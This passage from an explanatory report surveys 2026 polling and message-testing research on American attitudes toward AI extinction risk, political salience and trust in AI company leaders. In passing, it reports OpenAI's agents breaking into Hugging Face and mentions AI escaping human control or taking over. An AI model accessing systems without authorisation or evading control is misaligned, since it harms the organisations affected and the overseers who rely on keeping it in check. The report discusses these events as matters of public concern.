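Most of this range probably comes from how the questions were asked. The claim that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival is much weaker than the claim that it "will cause" extinction, so more people can be concerned about it. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, whereas only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split like everyone else, its total would have been 55% instead of 45%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to events between the two polls, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned.

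The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Of two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1%, one may say they are very concerned because the loss would be so great, and the other may say they aren't because it probably won't happen. A question about concern therefore can't show how many people expect extinction.

Some people also seem to say they are worried about almost any threat a pollster mentions. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). But 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so the 46% for AI surely includes many people who are only slightly worried.

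Naming a cause can also raise the share of people who are concerned. In the same poll, only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, far fewer than were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Something similar may have happened in February 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about "a technology" ending the human race and 41% were concerned. Three years earlier, 66% had been concerned about just one technology, nuclear weapons.

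The order of the questions mattered less than some critics expected. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about extinction straight after a question on pausing AI, which quoted the open letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". People complained online that this could skew the answers, so in the second poll YouGov asked about extinction first and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

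Adding a time limit to the question makes more difference. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, surveyed 2,444 American adults that April and estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The Public First poll set no time limit, which may be one reason its total was so high. The 17% of its respondents who said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity were more pessimistic than almost any expert. Hubinger's estimate of the probability, which alarmed many people, was just over 10%.

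Even fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. When Rethink Priorities allowed a single choice in 2023, about 4% chose AI.

Jain's 27% is probably the best estimate of how many Americans expect extinction, because the question was about likelihood. The higher figures show that many more people are uneasy about it.

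### Who is worried

Liberals and conservatives now differ more in their concern about extinction than they did in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 300 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about eight points.

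One possible reason is that President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have reassured conservatives or alarmed liberals. Another is that Republicans give more weight to AI's economic benefits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that growing the economy and competing with countries like China were highly important, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

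The size of the political gap depends on the question. In the Public First poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider when *The Economist* and YouGov asked about AI risks in general a few days later. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

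In the August 2025 poll, where people chose up to three causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. This doesn't mean Republicans were more afraid of it, because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI causing human extinction, against 37% of those who never used them, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the worry. Age might account for some of this difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

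Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. The question was about AI generally, so the answers may be a poor guide to worry about extinction. Concern is rising in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings.

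### Near-term harms worry more people

YouGov's spring 2026 survey asked about extinction and about fifteen other possible results of AI, with each person rating ten of the fifteen. These are some of the answers:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
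| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

At least twice as many people were "very concerned" about each of the fifteen other harms as about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's earlier experiments showed the same pattern. These results give no sign that extinction warnings have distracted people from near-term harms.

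Bias ranked last of the fifteen, although it had scored high in those experiments and is central to the case that Gebru and other critics make. The wording may partly explain this, since "the reinforcement of societal biases" is rather abstract and 19% of people were unsure how to answer. A question about software that rejects job applicants because of their race or age might have got a stronger response.

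Worry about human oversight spans both camps. A hospital that lets software decide who gets treatment has reduced oversight today, and a superintelligence that escaped control would be the extreme case. Six months later, about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, Ortutay and Sanders report. Many people who don't expect extinction evidently still fear losing control in some form.

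Job loss is the near-term harm with the clearest upward trend in public concern. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes rising concern in Pew's survey of 22 to 28 June 2026. In that survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 71% expected it to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before (TechSpot, *Pew survey*). Only 5% expected more jobs. On a question with no 20-year limit, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a faster rise in the share expecting fewer job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

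CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that by September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although many were optimistic about scientific advances. But when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

The 52% do not necessarily put near-term harms first, because "harm to humanity" could mean deepfakes or a terrorist using AI to design a virus, which is one way extinction might happen. But the result suggests that the danger most people have in mind is not the usual one of a superintelligence with its own goals.

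### Whether people rank AI as an important issue

Despite this worry, few voters consider AI a top issue. For Jain's poll, The Argument also asked voters for their two top issues, and only 6% named AI. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top issues.

About 27% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity, but only about 2% of voters both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of the believers, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These shares are calculated from rounded percentages, so the true figure for believers could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten believers considered at least two other issues more important.

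Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A voter who ranked AI third would count as not caring, and so would one who cares a great deal but sees no way to vote on it. About 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, which would make AI a poor reason for them to choose between candidates. Some of the 27% may also have given little thought to an unusual question.

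Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical as long as people don't see it in their own lives. YouGov's spring survey fits this well, since 61% of people expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Quinnipiac found a similar gap on jobs in March 2026, when 70% of adults said AI would reduce job opportunities but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

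Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, shows how the two fears can coexist. He brought up the killer robots in the *Terminator* films, but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About where AI was heading, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Rethink Priorities found signs of the same low salience in 2023. In its April survey, about 72% of adults said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. In its June survey of about 2,400 adults, about 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's call to make extinction risk a global priority, and 26% disagreed.

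It then asked people to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed with the statement, about 36% said other problems were more important, which was the most common reason. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. So an organisation trying to win over those who disagreed would need to do more than persuade them that extinction is possible.

The importance people give an issue can change quickly, though. Jain compares AI with abortion because polls gave little idea of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights nationally, would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. The comparison is limited because overturning *Roe* changed the law for millions of people at once, while an AI incident might affect almost nobody directly. The Argument's poll ended about a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so AI may rank higher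 now.

### How fast people want AI to develop

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but fewer want it to stop. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said the pace of AI development was too fast, 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast.

Support for a pause in AI development depends heavily on how many options a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many who chose a pause in the Public First poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.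 CBS News, which also polled in September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

That puts most of the public closer to Amodei's proposal for a slower pace than to the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. It doesn't mean people trust companies to set the pace, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

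*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports similar results from an earlier poll of 2,000 adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured a pause. The institute is a campaign group with an interest in such results, but the independent polls of 2026 make them easier to believe.

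YouGov tested in April 2023 whether slanted wording was inflating support for a pause. It randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about stopping some kinds of AI development for six months:

- With no arguments on either side, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- With the open letter's warning of "profound risks", 61% supported it and 19% opposed it.
- With that warning and the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

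These differences are small enough to be chance, since only about 330 people saw each version. The warning on its own therefore did little to change people's minds. But 69% had supported a pause in YouGov's larger poll a few days earlier, which used the same wording as the second version. That poll came soon after the letter appeared, and it didn't first ask people about eight other ways humanity might end. Rethink Priorities got a lower figure that month, with 51% in support and 25% opposed, probably in part because it offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose.

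### Whether September 2026 changed opinion

The September warnings reached a huge audience but may not have changed many minds. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39% of Americans had a negative view of AI, up from 36% in an earlier poll. Reuters called the 39% figure a new high.

With 1,277 respondents, the 39% figure has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. If the earlier poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is 2.7 × √2, or about 3.8 points. The three-point rise is smaller than that, so the true change in negative opinion could be anywhere between a fall of about one point and a rise of nearly seven.

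Quinnipiac found no rise between March and September 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. The large increase came before that, as only 44% had expected more harm than good in April 2025. Over the following year, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which suggests that many people may simply have made up their minds.

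However, a question about day-to-day life is a poor way to detect the effect of Coxon's posts, which were about extinction. Someone could find the posts convincing and still think AI was useful at work. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the headline of its late-September poll, and the responses to its extinction question are slight evidence that opinion moved on extinction specifically.

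Liberals made up about 27% of adults in a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov. If nobody else's views had changed since 2023, a 19-point rise among liberals would have added about five points to the national total. But that total was 45% in April 2026, a point lower than in 2023. Either liberals' concern rose mostly after April, or moderates had become less concerned by then. This is weak evidence because the April figure has a margin of error of 3.8 points, and it can't separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of the summer's incidents.

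Concern has also fallen before. In a survey of 1,110 adults from November and December 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, ten points lower than in April 2023, when the pause letter was in the news. Some of the fear that pollsters measured in September 2026 could also fade, unless new incidents sustain it.

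## Which messages persuade people and move them to act

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI need people to sign petitions, give money or change their votes, and worrying about AI doesn't reliably lead people to do any of these. The polls already suggested as much, since few of the voters who expect extinction rank AI among their top issues.

Research on other causes provides some of the best evidence that changing a belief and prompting an action are different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Participants could then sign on a separate website with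 their own name and email address. The persuasive conversations took about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

Chatbots that packed the conversation with facts about the issue changed attitudes most. But in the second experiment they won the fewest extra signatures of eight approaches, adding 16.2 points, against 23.7 for chatbots that could combine every technique. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same is true of warnings about AI, another argument about superintelligence may win over some sceptics, but people who already expect extinction may respond better to a specific request.

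Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much an approach changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced, but the second experiment had only eight approaches, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

Attention is also a poor guide to action. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* covers nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Posts that expressed outrage got more likes and reposts, but among petitions that spread equally widely, more outrage was associated with fewer signatures. The 169 million views of Coxon's first post are therefore weak evidence of how many people would act.

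### A test of eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) directly compared extinction with near-term harms as campaign messages. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

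They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it.

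Suppose three people each see the same four messages. Two pick jobs as the most compelling and one picks children, while two pick extinction as the least compelling and one picks weapons:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Children | 1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Weapons | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Extinction | 0 | 2 | −0.67 |

Unlike separate ratings, MaxDiff forces people to choose, but its scores are purely relative and always add up to zero. Extinction would have scored −0.67 whether all three people would have signed a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would ever have signed anything.

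In the actual test, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest average, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

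Each theme had three messages, so the wording of one can change a theme's rank. A single line about someone whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme scored about zero. Better writing might have improved the extinction messages too, although theme mattered more than message style across the whole test.

An average score also doesn't show how strongly people feel. If one person in twenty would march against extinction and everyone else found the idea silly, extinction would come last in a MaxDiff test, but the marchers would still fill a large square. The winning theme, jobs, has the opposite problem of broad concern that may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought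 it was up to them to retrain.

The paper names no outside funder. Its authors say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for extinction to come last. But they did have a strategy to defend, which is to mobilise people over everyday harms and then turn the pressure into rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce extinction risk. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that June, and *From catastrophic to concrete*, the summary on the Centre for Future Generations' website, presents the October test as validating those findings.

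### Why extinction messages might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. This idea is based on terror management theory, developed in the 1980s, according to which reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe. If so, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but also make them dismiss the message.

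The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI's ability doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as great after a year and 256 times after two. Someone who expected every three months to add only as much as the first three would guess 5 times and 9 times, and would find stories about AI rapidly improving itself unrealistic.

The third is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves. Parents, for example, can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

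Research on other subjects supports all three effects, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI. In a footnote, they also raise a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed Americans a nuclear war. They credit it with influencing public opinion and policy, even though nuclear war was also an existential threat that no one had experienced in full. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

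This reply defends the third explanation but weakens the first, that reminders of death make people shut out the message. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, reminds viewers of death about as vividly as any film could, so it should have failed if the first explanation were right. Their own evidence also counts against that explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, and the stories they consider most powerful are about teenagers' suicides. They could answer that a child's death is different from one's own, but that answer wouldn't apply to weapons of mass destruction, which threaten everybody.

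People can fear a nuclear bomb without understanding exponential growth, so the nuclear example doesn't count against the second explanation. But they also don't need to understand exponential growth to understand the claim that AI could kill everyone. They need it mainly to see why some researchers think this could happen soon.

A simpler explanation is that most people don't think AI will cause extinction. Only 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought it likely, and people who consider a disaster improbable have little reason to pick a warning about it as the most compelling message. A good argument or a real incident could reduce disbelief, but if the main obstacle is fear of death, more argument might make things worse.

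### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people responded to hearing the extinction argument at length. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

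About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. Each gave their p(doom), assuming that companies could develop AI "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median moved up by just one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their estimates tended to rise:

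| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the topic. The fall among experts comes from two people, who rated their own expertise. The newcomers may have changed their estimates most because more of the argument was new to them. They weren't just catching up with everyone else, since the groups started with similar estimates.

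None of the 15 relative newcomers lowered their estimate, which is some evidence against the idea that people dismiss messages about death. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so anyone who hates thinking about death probably stayed away. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and 93% of attendees agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority.

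The survey had no control group, and people answered the second time right after the talk, when some may have felt they ought to be more worried. Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, gave the talk and was one of the paper's two authors. The survey did not measure whether anyone later wrote to a politician or joined a group, so it is evidence only about belief.

A smaller pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants AI safety advocates to do more to inform the public, has similar limits. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read an alarming article may say it changed their minds because that seems to be the expected answer.

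The Harvard result and the message test are compatible, because an hour of argument can move interested people even if a one-line warning does little for the general public. Hoes and Gilardi's five extinction headlines, which are closer to a one-line warning, raised concern about extinction only slightly.

### Starting with problems people already see

Campaigners may be able to use both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. The research firm ran two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

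The first script told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. This script worked with men and women of both ideologies, and ran in this order:

1. **Current problems:** job losses, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy, and dehumanisation.
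2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face break-in.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. **Government action:** tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and other specific measures.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They started bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious had planned to move from present worries to future ones, but had not expected to need a real incident to make the future ones believable.

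This supports the view that disbelief is a bigger obstacle than fear of death. It also suggests that a danger doesn't have to affect people personally to worry them, since few participants presumably had any connection with Hugging Face.

However, Engagious changed several things between the rounds. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the higher-scoring claim that it is dehumanising. The firm didn't test the same material in a different order, so the groups can't show that the order itself mattered. Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores.

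Engagious does not name a client, but it was probably working for people who wanted regulation, because its script argued for safety rules and it calls the optimistic alternative the "opposition". It reports that the optimistic script was full of weak arguments, and a real opponent would presumably write a better one. But other research suggests that it is hard to persuade people with praise for AI. *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, tested quotations on American voters. The most popular favourable quotation was Altman's, about faster scientific progress, and 38% agreed with it.

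In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those measures may not need to mention extinction. Mentioning it might matter more to someone who wants a halt to superintelligence research, because a halt is much harder to justify by pointing to job losses or data centres.

### Petitions, marches and votes

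The closest thing to a randomised test of extinction messages against action is a British trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. A technology entrepreneur describes it in a forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, the results included:

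- environmental harms, 100
- job losses, 58
- harm to relationships, 38
- human extinction, 14

The leading harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm against the most effective one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which shows that people will act in a survey. But that figure covers all participants, whichever harm they read about, so it isn't evidence that environmental messages produced more signatures than extinction messages.

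Extinction messages came last in both the trial and the American test, but the results for jobs differed. The American test included no environmental messages, so one might have won there too. In a Manifund pitch to donors, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab asked for $52,750 to find out which messages AI safety campaigners should use. This gave it a reason to want a clear winner, but not any particular one. Because environmental harm came first, readers may want to know that the lab's recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund, though nothing suggests that this affected the result.

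A larger experiment gives a reason to doubt that messages about jobs would lead people to protest. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the rest read no statement. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points.

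The theme that Americans had ranked as most compelling changed people's opinions but didn't make them more ready to act. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups' opinions no longer differed.

Almost 43% of the study's participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% of all participants signed when given the link at the end of the survey, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Any test that asks people what they would do, as the MaxDiff test did, could overstate action by a similar amount. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the pessimistic statement led to more signatures. An Italian provincial government funded the research and had no evident interest in the result.

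Beyond the survey evidence, the forum post compares a protest in London with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The protest, held in February 2026, was the largest yet by the campaign group PauseAI and drew about 300 people. More than 1,800 people signed the petition, and the project did not go ahead. According to the post, over 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against data centres.

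The comparison is a bit unfair because marching takes much more effort than signing, and the Pennsylvanians could win by stopping a single building. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) also reports that the coalition behind the march wanted binding citizens' assemblies on AI as well as a global pause on frontier research, so the march was not purely about extinction.

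Extinction messages can collect signatures. The campaign group ControlAI says more than 200,000 people have signed its *Sign our open statement*, which opens with the threat of human extinction and calls for binding rules. But that total depends on how many people saw the statement. If one reader in a hundred signs, a group needs 20 million readers to reach 200,000 signatures. ControlAI has paid for a large audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a video creator got 1.6 million.

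Evidence about votes is the most limited. *Polling as Propaganda*, a hostile review by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested which messages about AI increased support for Democrats. One tested advertisement claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Even if the advertisement won votes, that would not show that an accurate account of job losses would do the same.

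In June 2026 Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate who opposed a $165 billion data centre in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, won her primary for local office. Senator Bernie Sanders had also endorsed her, so it is unclear how many votes she gained by opposing the data centre.

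## Whether the people giving the warnings are believed, and whether other experts agree

Conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups did not find warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convincing. People can reject such warnings because they think the executives are insincere or mistaken. How the companies and their staff behave gives some evidence of whether the executives are sincere, and surveys of AI researchers show how many other experts share their fears.

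### Whether company leaders mean it

People often suspect that chief executives who call their products dangerous are advertising the products' power. By September 2026 the executives also had other things to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, pointed to the coming congressional elections and the stock-market listings that investors expected from both companies. Analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the companies were also more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance or the use of AI in war.

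The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who resigned, from Hinton in 2023 to Coxon in 2026. They gave up jobs at some of the world's most valuable companies, and several criticised their employers as they left, which makes it unlikely that their warnings were advertising. Fortune (2026) points out that Hinton also left before there was any real public backlash against AI for a warning to exploit. The evidence is weaker for people who joined or started a competitor. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own AI company.

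Resignations are weak evidence about the sincerity of the executives who stayed. The main evidence that they are sincere is that they have asked for limits on their own business. An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. A call for regulation is harder to interpret, because a large company may be able to afford rules that its smaller rivals can't.

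The executives have been fairly consistent. Altman said in a 2023 interview that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. OpenAI already had products to sell in 2023, so marketing could still have been a motive. For most of the executives, the likeliest explanation is probably that they believe the warnings and also see their commercial value.

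### Believed but not trusted

About half of Americans think AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, according to the September 2026 Public First poll for *Politico*. The Express Tribune reported that 26% called the warnings marketing. The rest gave neither answer.

Yet a Quinnipiac University poll that month found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot.

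Many people must think the leaders' warnings are sincere but still distrust the leaders. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in them. Even if all of those respondents thought the warnings were sincere, roughly another quarter of Americans would have to think so too, despite distrusting the leaders. This minimum is rough because it combines two polls with different samples, and because Quinnipiac asked about AI company leaders in general, including those who have never given such a warning.

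A person can reasonably hold both views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Passengers who believed this would have good reason to distrust Boeing. Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. But outsiders hear a safety warning from a company that is carrying on regardless.

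Trust also depends on perceived competence and motives. Someone might believe that Amodei is frightened and still doubt that a company under pressure from investors will act on that fear. This would help explain why the same Quinnipiac respondents overwhelmingly wanted independent safety standards.

### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 a large group of critics made this complaint about Anthropic in particular. They published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before the company's shares were due to start trading. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

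The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence extinction warning that Amodei signed in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists its three main charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its safety policy by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.
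- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about pausing matters most for judging sincerity. A promise to pause is more convincing than a warning because a company can lose a great deal by keeping it. Anthropic withdrew its promise, though it could still defend that with the industry's usual reason, that less careful competitors would otherwise get ahead.

None of this shows that Anthropic's leaders are lying about the danger, since people can think a race is dangerous and also think they had better win it. In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety complains of a "disconnect" between the company's safety branding and its conduct, which is a charge of hypocrisy or self-deception more than of inventing a threat.

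The signers could agree on this because they didn't have to agree about extinction. They included Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Gary Marcus, who calls that a fantasy. Others were Meetali Jain, whose organisation, Tech Justice Law, is suing OpenAI over a teenager's death, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". This is close to the "incompletely theorized agreement" that Sætra and Danaher recommended, although criticising one company is much easier than agreeing on a law.

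Some signers also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded Musk's AI company, xAI, and now runs another AI company.

### What researchers estimated in 2023

Researchers who don't run AI companies have less to gain from alarming people. The best-known survey of their opinions is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Most were randomly given one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

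| Cause and time limit | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
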